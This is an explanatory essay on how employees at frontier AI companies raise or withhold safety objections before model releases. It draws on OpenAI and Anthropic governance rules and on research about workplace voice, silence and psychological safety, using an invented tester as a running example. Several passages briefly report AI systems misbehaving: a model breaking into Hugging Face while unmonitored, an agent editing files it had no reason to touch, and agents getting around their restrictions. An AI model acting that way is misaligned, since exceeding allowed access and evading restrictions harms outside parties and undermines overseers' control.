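# When safety objections from AI company staff are voiced, heard or suppressed

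## How a release is decided at an AI company and who can object

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They take a new model through several steps before the public can use it, and at each step someone decides whether to continue. Engineers and researchers sometimes think the company is about to move on too early. A readiness objection is a staff member's claim that a model, test or safeguard is not ready for the next step.

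Outsiders can rarely raise a safety objection before a release, because they cannot examine the model unless the company gives them access. For weeks or months, nearly everyone who could spot a fault works for the company. Hospitals and engineering organisations have a similar problem when nurses or engineers see danger before their superiors do. Most research on why people speak up or keep quiet comes from such workplaces.

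### From training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff) and external deployment. Dividing it further, into training, internal use, testing, the safety report, sign-off and release, makes it easier to see where objections arise. These steps overlap a good deal, since staff test a model while they are still training it and many of them use it long before customers do.

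Training begins with a very large body of text and, for current models, ends with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards successful attempts. The engineers running the training job usually see trouble first because they watch the logs. Research managers typically decide whether the run continues. Someone might object that the sandbox, the computing environment meant to be sealed off while the model works in it, has an open route to the internet, and that the run should stop until somebody closes it.

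Companies sometimes stop at this stage. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early tests suggested that another model, Astra, might be exceptionally good at hacking. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest release candidates for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it was still drafting rules to make this routine.

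Once staff start using the model for their own coding and research, any engineer may be the first to notice something odd, such as an agent editing files it had no reason to touch. A typical objection would be that the model should not have write access to the main code base until monitoring covers it. Outsiders learn little about who decides at this stage, and often only later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the company's review before internal deployment. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the company 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, and staff can be using the model throughout that period.

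Capability tests measure what a model could do for someone who tried hard to misuse it, and safeguard tests measure whether the protections work. The specialists who run the tests see the weak points first, sometimes together with third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that a company lets examine its models or records. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, lists four that work on site: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Objections at this stage tend to be technical, such as that the test stopped too early or that nobody seriously tried to get the model to show the dangerous behaviour. Who does this work can also be in dispute. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says that the team remains.

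Staff write up the results for publication. The people who ran the tests are best placed to notice when the draft claims more than their data support, and asking for a correction is also a readiness objection. Senior executives then decide whether to sign off. After release, users find faults that no tester thought of, and objections become requests to restrict or withdraw the release rather than delay it.

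Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026, wrote in a letter to the company's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else". They had an interest in making this claim, but it looks right for training and testing. It is probably too narrow for internal use, since an ordinary programmer with no safety role may spend more hours with the model than anyone on the safety team.

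### The formal decision points

A safety framework is a company's published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training, use or release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests on every covered model and compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or ask for deeper study.

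OpenAI sets two risk thresholds for its models, "High" and "Critical". A "High" model significantly expands existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development. Staff describe the planned protections in a Safeguards Report, and the advisory group then recommends release, more checks or stronger protections. Objections about smaller harms, even well-founded ones, fall outside this procedure and must be raised another way.

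This version dates from April 2025 but was still in force in 2026. In May 2026, when OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion text for Californian and European rules, it described this version as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). In August the company announced that it would revise the document.

Anthropic organises the matter around periodic Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months instead of with each release. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public, it publishes a separate analysis. The two companies divide the powers like this:

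| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the evidence before the decision | Safety Advisory Group | Staff invited to give feedback; usually trusted outsiders too |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| What the board does | Can review and reverse the decision | Receives the decision, the report and staff feedback after approval |
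| What staff can see | A summary of results and recommendation, on request, with limits | Full report for at least 200 employees; lightly redacted version for all regular-clearance staff |

At both companies, the chief executive makes the final decision on an ordinary release. At Anthropic, the decision is made jointly with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its advisory group for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". A staff member who convinces the whole group therefore secures only a recommendation.

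The chief executive answers to the board. OpenAI (2025) stated that the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) adds that OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security, a concession that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained when they allowed its restructuring. Read strictly, this bars the directors from weighing lost revenue, but it helps an objector only if the objection reaches them.

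Under Anthropic's procedure, written staff feedback goes to the chief executive with the report, and afterwards to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with the power to elect directors. This helps objectors, because the board and the trust receive even objections that did not prevail. But they normally receive them after the decision, and the procedure does not require anyone to answer the person who objected. The board and the trust must approve in advance only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because rivals' models already pose the same danger.

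The rules also determine what an objector can appeal to. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The February 2026 version changed this commitment substantially. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. An employee who could once say "we promised to stop in this situation" must now more often argue that the benefits do not justify the risk, which is a judgement for the two people who sign. Discretion can also favour caution. In November 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

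OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated August 7, 2026, reported that tests over the previous few days, together with expert assessments, had led the company to conclude the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level for its model Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. By September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had designated Astra its first Critical model. Its framework requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard, but on August 7 OpenAI had only failed to rule that level out. The August announcement credits test results and experts and mentions no individual who asked for a halt, which suggests that a company can pause work without anyone having to object.

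Elsewhere in the industry, it is harder to tell who has authority over a release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for governance was 20%. The frameworks often left unclear who had the final decision or a veto, and an employee who does not know this does not know whom to convince. The scored texts predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, so the individual scores are out of date.

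### Noticing, voicing, being heard, prevailing

People often say that a company "ignored warnings" when they mean one of several different things. An invented case helps to separate them.

Ruth tests models for hacking ability at a company that plans to release a coding agent in six days. The agent scored just under the danger threshold, but the raw logs show that the test software cut off about a third of the attempts at a time limit. Some of those attempts were making progress, so the score may be too low. A rerun with longer limits would take nine days. Ruth has no evidence that the agent is dangerous, but she objects that the test cannot yet support a claim that it is safe.

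Ruth might never have noticed, because the dashboard shows a score under the line and she has four other tests to finish. Something similar happened on a larger scale at OpenAI. According to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). People cannot object to behaviour that nobody is watching, so this is a failure but not silence, which means holding back a concern one has.

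Voice means choosing to tell someone at work who could act on a concern. Complaining to a friend at lunch counts only if the friend has some say in the matter. Even if Ruth notices a problem, she may keep quiet because she is afraid, expects no result, or is not sure she is right.

Ruth may object and still not be heard. An objection is heard when it reaches someone with power over the decision, that person weighs it on its merits, and the objector gets an answer with reasons. Ruth's manager might reduce her two-page note to "minor timeout noise" in the Capabilities Report, so the advisory group never learns what she found. Or the group might receive her full note the evening before the launch and return it marked "noted".

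Whether an objection prevails is separate from whether it was heard, so a count of how often objectors win is a poor measure of how well a company listens. The chief executive might read the note, ask how far such reruns have moved scores in the past, learn that it was a point or two, and release on time to a small group of customers while the rerun goes ahead. If someone explains this to Ruth, she was heard even though she lost, perhaps rightly. Or a data centre might fail and delay the launch by two weeks, in which case Ruth gets her rerun although nobody considered her argument.

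Some problems are lost at each stage before they reach the chief executive, and the losses add up. Suppose a company has 100 real problems in a year, of which staff notice 80, mention 40 and get a proper hearing for 20. The chief executive learns of only those 20, and so cannot tell the company from a much safer one that had 20 problems and whose staff reported them all.

### Where the study of voice and silence comes from

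The word "voice" in this sense goes back to the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Hirschman asked what people do when a firm, organisation or state they depend on gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change things from within, which he called voice. Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes people slower to leave and so gives voice more of a chance.

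When leaving is easy, fewer people may stay to complain, because those who care most about quality are often the first to go. One of Hirschman's examples was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad despite competition from trucks because the customers who would have complained loudest had switched to trucks and public money covered the loss. But a believable threat to leave also gives a complaint more force. Both effects seem likely among AI researchers, who can often find work at a rival. Their employer has reason to listen to them, but may also lose the people who would have objected next time.

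Hirschman knew that some loyal members suffer quietly, but silence was not his main subject. "Organizational Silence", a 2000 article by Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, argues that widespread silence is caused more by the organisation than by timid individuals. In their account, managers who dislike bad news, think they know best and see disagreement as unhealthy centralise decisions and ask for little feedback. Employees talk to each other and come to share a belief that speaking up is useless or dangerous. Morrison and Milliken did not test this theory. Later researchers have gathered evidence on its different parts, but the quality of that evidence varies widely.

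### What kinds of evidence there are

Most of the numbers come from surveys. Researchers ask employees how safe they feel, how their manager behaves and how often they speak up, and look for correlations between the answers. A correlation is a number from −1 to +1 that shows how closely two measures rise and fall together, but not whether one causes the other. A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies to estimate the average relationship and how much it varies. The main weakness of surveys, which pooling does not fix, is that the same person often reports both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. A cheerful employee, for example, may rate both the boss and their own frankness highly simply because they are cheerful.

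In a simulation, researchers watch what people do instead of asking them. A junior doctor might work through a mock emergency in which an actor, playing the senior doctor, makes a dangerous mistake. A simulation can show cause and effect if researchers randomly vary one thing, such as how the senior doctor behaves. But participants know that no patient will die and no career is at stake, and fear of consequences is a large part of what researchers want to study.

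Accident inquiries examine decisions with real stakes, often using sworn testimony and internal memos. But investigators start from a disaster and work back to the warning that someone dismissed, and they seldom look at similar warnings that managers dismissed without a disaster following. This selection makes the warning before the disaster look clearer than it was at the time.

Company documents, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, are good evidence of what a company has promised and who holds formal power, but weak evidence of what happens just before a launch. The first limitation Stelling and colleagues list for their own scoring is that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice.

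Leaks and letters from former staff can fill part of that gap, but whoever discloses the information chooses what to include and usually has a side in the dispute. Korbak and colleagues, for example, are first-hand witnesses to what they did at OpenAI, but they are hardly neutral. The three also claim in their letter that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak, but they had already left the workplace they are describing.

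## Why staff speak up or stay silent

It is hard to tell from outside whether someone who says nothing is holding back a concern. Ruth, the tester whose software cut off a third of the hacking attempts, might be one of six people in a meeting where the release manager asks for objections. Nobody objects, so the manager can't tell who has concerns. Two of the six have read the raw logs and agree with the release because they think the score is good enough. One has never opened the logs and has no concern to hold back. The other three think the test was too weak, but one expects the launch to go ahead whatever anybody says, another is up for promotion, and Ruth does not want to humiliate the friend who set the time limit.

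Loyalty is harder to tell apart from silence, because it could keep Ruth quiet for the sake of the launch or make her speak for the sake of the company's reputation. Whether a delay counts as silence depends on how much time is left. If she takes a day to check the logs before writing to anyone, she is being careful, but with six days to go, a week of checking amounts to silence. People can also be partly silent. If Ruth thinks the release should wait but writes only that the team "may want to look at time limits at some point", she has mentioned the problem without objecting to the release.

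### Resignation, fear and protecting others

*Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs* (Van Dyne, Ang and Botero, 2003) sorts silence by motive. Acquiescent silence comes from having given up on changing anything. Defensive silence comes from fear for oneself. Prosocial silence protects other people or the organisation, as when Ruth spares her friend. *International Differences in Employee Silence Motives* (Knoll, Götz and colleagues, 2021) adds opportunistic silence, which serves the person's own convenience. An example is an engineer who doesn't mention a weak test because she would have to rerun it over the weekend.

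A company that wants to hear more objections would have to treat each of these people differently. A promise not to punish anyone may help the person up for promotion. It does little for the one who has given up, who needs to see an objection change something, or for Ruth, who needs a way to report the fault without shaming anybody. Van Dyne and colleagues proposed, but did not test, that observers misread the motives for silence more often than the motives for speech. If they are right, managers may well choose the wrong remedy.

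There is better evidence that the motives are distinct. Knoll and colleagues gave a questionnaire in 21 languages to 8,222 people in 33 countries, and the answers separated into the four motives as the theory predicted. Morrison (2022), in *Employee Voice and Silence*, a review of 158 papers, highlights their finding that countries whose people accept large differences in power had more resigned and protective silence, but not more fearful silence. Employees in a steep hierarchy may therefore stay quiet for reasons other than fear.

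### Warnings and suggestions

In *Psychological Antecedents of Promotive and Prohibitive Voice* (2012), Liang, Farh and Farh distinguished promotive voice, which suggests an improvement, from prohibitive voice, which warns of harm or asks for something to stop. If Ruth proposed longer time limits for the next round of tests, that would be promotive and would not delay a launch. Asking for a rerun before this release would be prohibitive, as are most readiness objections.

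According to Morrison, people tend to feel proud after suggesting improvements (promotive voice) and more anxious after warning about problems (prohibitive voice). A company may therefore get plenty of ideas from its staff but few warnings.

Morrison also notes that the standard questionnaires do not ask about reporting misconduct, harassment or fraud, and that researchers have tended to treat helping others as the same as helping the organisation. This limits how far the research applies to AI companies, where a readiness objection may cost the company money and benefit strangers. Hospital research is a closer match, because people who speak up about safety in a hospital do so mainly for the patients, as Okuyama, Wagner and Bijnen (2014) point out in *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*.

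### Reasons people give for their own silence

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees who were taking part-time MBA classes. The employees worked in finance, consulting, advertising, pharmaceuticals and other industries, and had been in their jobs for four years on average. Thirty-four of them (85%) had at some point felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with their bosses. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up.

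Most people gave several reasons for staying silent. Twelve feared a negative label, such as "troublemaker" or "complainer". Eleven worried about damaging relationships they relied on, ten thought that speaking up would make no difference, nine feared punishment such as losing a job or a promotion, and eight did not want to hurt someone else. The counts differ by only one from each reason to the next, so the ranking means very little. But the list suggests that losing their job is only a small part of what people fear.

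Milliken and colleagues speculated that once people see a coworker as a troublemaker, they read even an innocent question from that person as an attack. The coworker would lose credibility and then the relationships needed to get anything done. This would explain why people in no danger of losing their jobs still keep quiet.

Futility, the belief that speaking up will change nothing, also came up in a more specific form when a man in the entertainment industry said his superiors were unable to hear him. He asked, "If they are not hearing – how hard do you push?"

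The 85% figure is easy to misuse because it is the share of people who could remember at least one such occasion, not the share of concerns they withheld. The participants had volunteered for a study about speaking to superiors, and the interviewers asked them for examples of silence. They also talked mostly about everyday matters. The most common topic was a colleague's or boss's poor performance, while eight people mentioned ethics or fairness.

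### Rules that nobody states

Explanations based on fear or futility suggest that people consider speaking and decide against it. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) examines beliefs that people take for granted about when speaking up is risky or out of place. Interviews at a large corporation identified the beliefs, and a survey tested how common they were elsewhere. Two further studies built questionnaires for five of the beliefs and found that these beliefs helped predict silence beyond what other known factors could explain.

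The five beliefs that Detert and Edmondson measured are that:

- the boss identifies with the current way of doing things and will take criticism personally;
- one needs solid data or a solution before speaking;
- one should not go over the boss's head;
- one should not embarrass the boss;
- speaking up damages a career.

The belief that people need solid data before speaking up makes it especially hard to raise a readiness objection, because the objection is often that data are missing. Only the rerun Ruth is asking for could produce the evidence her colleagues would want from her. If she shares their belief, she may drop the matter because it feels premature, even if she isn't afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson as saying that people sometimes experience their reluctance as "a sense of inappropriateness" rather than intense fear.

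### Whether voice and silence are opposites

How often people speak up at work is only weakly related to how often they withhold concerns. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) pooled earlier research and found a correlation of −0.15 between the two. On a single issue, a person either raises the concern or does not, but over a year an engineer can file thirty bug reports and withhold two serious doubts, while a colleague with few concerns rarely speaks up and withholds little.

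Voice and silence also had different predictors. Across the 162 papers in the meta-analysis, Sherf and colleagues compared perceived impact (the belief that one can influence what happens at work) with psychological safety (the belief that one can take interpersonal risks without punishment). Of the variation in voice that their statistical model could predict, perceived impact accounted for 67% and psychological safety for 28%. For silence, perceived impact accounted for 11% and psychological safety for 85%. The model left a good deal of the variation between people unexplained.

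The researchers then followed employees for six months. Earlier beliefs about impact and safety predicted later voice and silence, but earlier voice and silence did not predict later beliefs. This makes it less likely that speaking up or staying silent shapes the beliefs, though something else, such as a change of manager, could still affect both beliefs and behaviour. *When is silence golden?* (2022), a meta-analysis of 168 samples with 63,134 employees, likewise found that factors linked to both voice and silence predicted them to different degrees.

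If these results hold at AI companies, which is uncertain, heavy use of an objections channel is poor evidence that staff are raising all their concerns. *A Perspective on the Role of Human Behaviors in Software Development* (Sánchez-Gordón and Akbar, 2023) describes voice and silence as under-explored in software engineering and presents a plan to test Sherf's theory on software teams, but it reports no results.

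### A worked example

Milliken and colleagues compared the decision to keep quiet with an expected-utility calculation, in which a person multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose Ruth thinks her objection has a 5% chance of changing the release and a 10% chance of harming her. On an arbitrary scale of how much each outcome matters to her, changing the release is worth 100 and the harm is worth -80.

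Her expected gain is 0.05 × 100 = 5 and her expected loss is 0.10 × 80 = 8. The net is −3, so she stays silent, although she cares more about the release than about the harm to herself.

| Ruth's situation | Expected gain | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| Chance of changing the release doubles to 10% | 10 | 8 | +2 |
| Risk of harm halves to 5% | 5 | 4 | +1 |
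| Risk halves, but chance of changing the release is only 1% | 1 | 4 | −3 |

With these values, speaking up is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is more than four-fifths of the risk. Doubling the chance of success or halving the risk is enough to reverse the result. In the last row, the company has halved Ruth's risk, but she is exactly as far from speaking up as she was at the start, which shows that protection has limited effect on people who expect nothing to change.

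Hospital staff seem to consider both how safe it is to speak up and how effective it will be. Okuyama and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of doctors and nurses and found that both perceptions influenced whether people spoke up. Nurses in one of the studies saw raising a concern as high in risk and low in benefit, the same view Ruth starts with.

All these probabilities are guesses and may be wrong. Milliken and colleagues note that frightened people more easily remember things that confirm their fear, and so may overestimate the danger. If the real risk is 5% and Ruth believes it is 10%, she keeps quiet when, by her own values, she ought to speak.

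### What the calculation leaves out

Some people don't weigh the risks and benefits of speaking up. Okuyama and colleagues list a sense of responsibility towards patients and identification with one's professional role among the influences on speaking up. Giving Ruth 4 extra points for a clear conscience, which would bring her total to +1, would misrepresent this sense of duty. If Ruth thinks that reporting bad tests is simply what a tester does, she will still do it when the risk goes up by a few points.

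The example also leaves out any harm that staying silent does to Ruth. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice*, which pooled 84 studies, found that people who withheld more and spoke up less were more burnt out. Silence may wear people out, or exhausted people may stop bothering to speak. If the first is even partly true, keeping quiet harms Ruth somewhat, and the gap between speaking up and staying silent is smaller than it looks.

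A more serious omission is that Ruth may not be the only one who knows. In Milliken's interviews, 26 of the 34 people who had kept quiet thought colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. Suppose ten colleagues have seen Ruth's logs and each has a 20% chance of speaking. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If one objection has the same effect as several, Ruth's adds something only when none of the ten speaks, which is about 11% of the time, and her expected gain drops from 5 to about 0.5. Her colleagues can all reason the same way, in which case nobody speaks.

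Other people can also make speaking up easier, since ten engineers who object together are harder to dismiss as cranks and harder to punish. If a joint objection has a 20% chance of success and carries a 2% risk for each person, Ruth's total becomes 20 − 1.6 = 18.4. This may be part of the appeal of collective letters, such as the July 2026 letter signed by more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, according to Fortune (2026). But it is hard to find the other nine, because while they stay silent they appear to agree with the company.

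### Evidence from software and AI companies

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers what ethical concerns they had and what they felt able to do about them. The 115 survey responses and 21 interviews came from five continents and covered non-profits, contractors and firms outside the technology industry. The concerns ranged from military uses to privacy. Insecure personal circumstances and company incentives limited what people could do, and even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns.

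Widder and colleagues conclude that ethics programmes should go beyond helping engineers recognise problems and help them build the power, including collective power, to resolve them. This fits the example, since recognising the fault more clearly does not change any of Ruth's probabilities. It also fits research by Morrison, See and Pan, who found in a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers, that feeling powerless plays a key part in silence. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* summarises their work. But the engineers in Widder's study had agreed to talk about their ethical concerns, so they probably have more of them than the average engineer. Some objections are also to a product's purpose, such as its use as a weapon, which is different from objecting that a test stopped too early, where the engineer and the company may want the same thing.

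IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on a January 2026 paper by researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Of 421 developers surveyed in 2024, more than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Most said they would turn a blind eye if their work put them in a compromising position. They were predicting their own behavior, though, and may be braver or more timid when the situation arises.

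People whose job is AI ethics face a version of the same problem, even though the company pays them to raise concerns. In interviews, such staff have said that their colleagues were generally friendly but their companies were organised around launching products. Work that might have delayed a launch was the most likely to go undone, and staff found it hard to prove what their efforts had prevented. They also took considerable personal risks when they raised ethical issues, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds. In the example's terms, both the chance of success and the risk of harm discouraged them from speaking up.

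Encouraging candour may not help all staff speak up. Einola, Hekkala and Nordbäck (2026), in *Speaking up, falling silent*, followed a new technology company for six years. It encouraged candour and let people manage themselves, but some roles were much more clearly defined than others. Speaking up became concentrated in certain occupations, which were also divided by gender, and staff came to share beliefs about whose knowledge counted. One company cannot show how common this is, but the study suggests asking which staff speak up at an AI company as well as how many, since the programmer who notices an agent misbehaving may not belong to a group whose technical judgement others respect.

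Very little direct evidence exists on frontier AI companies. Sumability's *AI Lab Workers Flag Safety Gaps*, a brief second-hand summary of a report on AI labs, mentions employees who feared losing influence if they spoke out. This evidence is weak, but the fear it describes resembles what Milliken's interviewees said about labels and relationships.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that works on protections for AI employees, has tried to collect better data through an anonymous survey open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey, which Coventry University's ethics board approved, asks what concerns staff know of, what stops them from speaking, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels staff use. AIWI promised a report, but the survey was still open in June 2026 and no results appear to have come out by early December.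 Any results will need careful reading because respondents don't have to name their employer, so AIWI has to judge whether they really work at these companies from how they reached the survey and how they answer questions about the industry. People with a grievance may also be more likely to take part.

### Shares, job offers and the mission

AI companies often pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become theirs, over several years. Someone who expects to lose unvested shares along with the job has more to fear from speaking up. If unvested shares raise Ruth's possible loss from 80 to 140, her total falls from −3 to −9. Until 2024, OpenAI let departing staff keep even their vested shares only if they promised not to disparage the company, according to The Information. But shares can also make people bolder. An early employee who has sold enough of them to live on has less to fear from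 dismissal than a recent hire on the same team.

Ruth's shares also affect what she stands to gain by objecting. If her objection delays the release, the shares might lose value, but a disaster after release might lower their value much further. Which risk matters more to her probably depends on how likely she thinks a disaster is and how soon she expects to sell.

Staff lose less if they can easily find another job. Widder (2022), in *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it*, argued that software engineers were in such demand that they could leave over an ethical concern and lose little or no pay. The engineers in the 2023 study had fewer options, and a good job market does not help everyone equally, because a person's visa may depend on their current job. If 50 of Ruth's 80 points of loss are income, and a quick job offer saves 40 of those 50, her loss falls to 40 and her total becomes +1.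 The rest of her loss is harder to replace, because a new employer cannot give her back her colleagues or her access to the model she was worried about.

Hirschman's account of exit suggests that a good outside offer may make an employee's objection more likely to succeed, or may lead her to leave without objecting.

Belief in the company's mission is the hardest factor to classify, because it can encourage either speech or silence. A researcher who joined to make AI safe may value stopping a bad release at 200 instead of 100, which brings the total to +2. The same researcher may dread losing a place among the people who make the decisions, which raises the loss. Much depends on what the researcher thinks a delay would do. If Ruth applies Anthropic's argument against stopping alone to her own employer, she may value a nine-day delay at only 30. Her total is then 1.5 − 8 = −6.5, and she may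 keep quiet because she sincerely believes that silence is safer.

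## Psychological safety and what it predicts

In Sherf's meta-analysis, psychological safety predicted silence far better than perceived impact did, so a company that wants to hear readiness objections has good reason to care about it. Researchers use the term more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, where it can mean anything from a friendly office to a relaxed attitude to mistakes.

### The definition and the questionnaire

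*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) defines team psychological safety as a belief shared by a team's members that they can take risks with one another without being embarrassed, rejected or punished. These are everyday risks, such as looking incompetent by admitting an error or asking for help. Members mostly take the belief for granted and rarely discuss it. Because the belief must be shared, a team is not psychologically safe if one engineer speaks freely and five others are afraid to.

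To measure it, Edmondson asked team members to rate seven statements from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). Three of the statements are negative, and researchers reverse those answers by subtracting them from 8. Ruth, the tester with the truncated hacking test, might answer like this:

| Statement, paraphrased | Ruth's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The team often holds mistakes against people (reversed) | 2 | 6 |
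| Members can bring up problems and tough issues | 6 | 6 |
| People sometimes reject others for being different (reversed) | 1 | 7 |
| Taking a risk on this team is safe | 5 | 5 |
| Asking other members for help is difficult (reversed) | 2 | 6 |
| Nobody here would deliberately undermine my work | 7 | 7 |
| The team values and uses my particular skills | 6 | 6 |

Her scores add up to 43, an average of 6.1. The teams in Edmondson's study averaged 5.25.

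A team's score is the average of its members' scores, which can hide disagreement. Three people at 7 and three at 3 average 5, as do six people at 5, but only the second team shares a belief. Edmondson therefore checked whether teammates agreed. Differences between teams accounted for about 39% of the variation in answers on psychological safety, compared with 4% for job involvement, which is more personal.

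Every statement is about the respondent's own team. None asks about senior executives, or whether speaking up would change anything.

### Trust, comfort, job security and low standards

Trust is the concept closest to psychological safety. In *Psychological Safety*, Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017) distinguish the two by who gives the benefit of the doubt. Ruth trusts her colleagues if she gives it to them, and feels psychologically safe if she expects them to give it to her when she takes a risk. She could trust a colleague to design a good test and still expect him to be cold to her for a month if she questioned it. Edmondson admitted that her data could not conclusively separate the two ideas.

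Comfort is a worse guide, because research on groupthink has found that close-knit groups can be less willing to disagree. Ruth's answers in the table suggest that she feels safe, but she may still say nothing about the time limit to spare her friend, and the questionnaire has no item about staying silent for that reason.

Job security depends more on the employer and the law than on teammates, and even candid teammates can't stop a company from firing someone. An employee who can't be fired may work with people who sneer at every question, while a contractor in the last month of a contract may work on a very candid team.

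On one open hospital team, high standards were the reason for speaking up. Edmondson quotes a nurse there who said that mistakes were serious because the drugs were toxic, "so you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager". A nurse on another team in the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!"

### Why better hospital teams seemed to make more mistakes

These quotations come from an earlier project, reported in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996). Edmondson expected hospital units with better leadership and working relationships to make fewer drug errors. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals, using patients' charts, daily visits and confidential reports from staff. The rate of detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days across the units. But units whose members rated their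 nurse manager's coaching highly had more detected errors, with a correlation of 0.74.

The pattern remained after adjusting for the severity of patients' illness. Edmondson concluded that staff in the better-led units were more willing to reveal their errors. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey answers, observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit that was clearly out of place. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) describes nurse managers in the more open units who often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes. Managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, and one nurse there recalled being made to feel "like a two-year-old who had been bad".

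The most convincing evidence is that the manager's coaching correlated more strongly with errors known only from voluntary reports (0.79) than with errors that also turned up in chart review (0.31, not statistically significant). Chart review depends much less on anyone's willingness to admit mistakes. With only eight units, though, all of these figures are rough.

The number of detected errors is the number of errors made multiplied by the share detected. Suppose one hospital unit makes 10 errors per thousand patient days and detects 80% of them, while another makes 20 and detects 20%. The first unit records 8 errors and the second records 4, so the second looks twice as safe although it makes twice as many errors. If a new manager gets the second unit to reveal 60% of its errors, its recorded errors triple to 12 while patients are no worse off.

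Edmondson's data could not separate errors made from errors detected, so she did not claim that open units make fewer errors. An AI company that counts incident reports or readiness objections has the same difficulty, since a rise might mean that its models are getting worse or that its staff are speaking more freely. A manager whose bonus depends on a low count also has a reason to prefer that staff stay silent.

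One partial remedy is to also count incidents in a way that doesn't depend on staff being willing to report them. If an automated scan of the logs found 50 cases of an agent getting around its restrictions, and staff had already reported 10 of them, the reporting rate would be about 20%. This would work only for incidents that a scan can detect. For example, a scan would miss a test that had stopped too early unless someone had set it up to check for that.

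### How strongly it predicts voice and learning

For the 1999 paper, Edmondson surveyed 427 members of 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer. Psychological safety correlated at 0.80 with learning behaviour, which included seeking feedback, discussing errors and asking for help. When managers outside the team rated its learning behaviour, the correlation fell to 0.60. The higher figure is therefore probably due in part to the same people answering both sets of questions. The questions also overlap, since one safety item is about whether members can bring up tough issues and one learning item is about whether they speak up to test assumptions.

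Psychological safety also predicted how well outsiders thought a team performed, but not once learning behaviour was taken into account. This fits Edmondson's theory that feeling safe helps customers only if people use it to find and fix problems. However, the survey took place at one time, so it could not show which of these came first.

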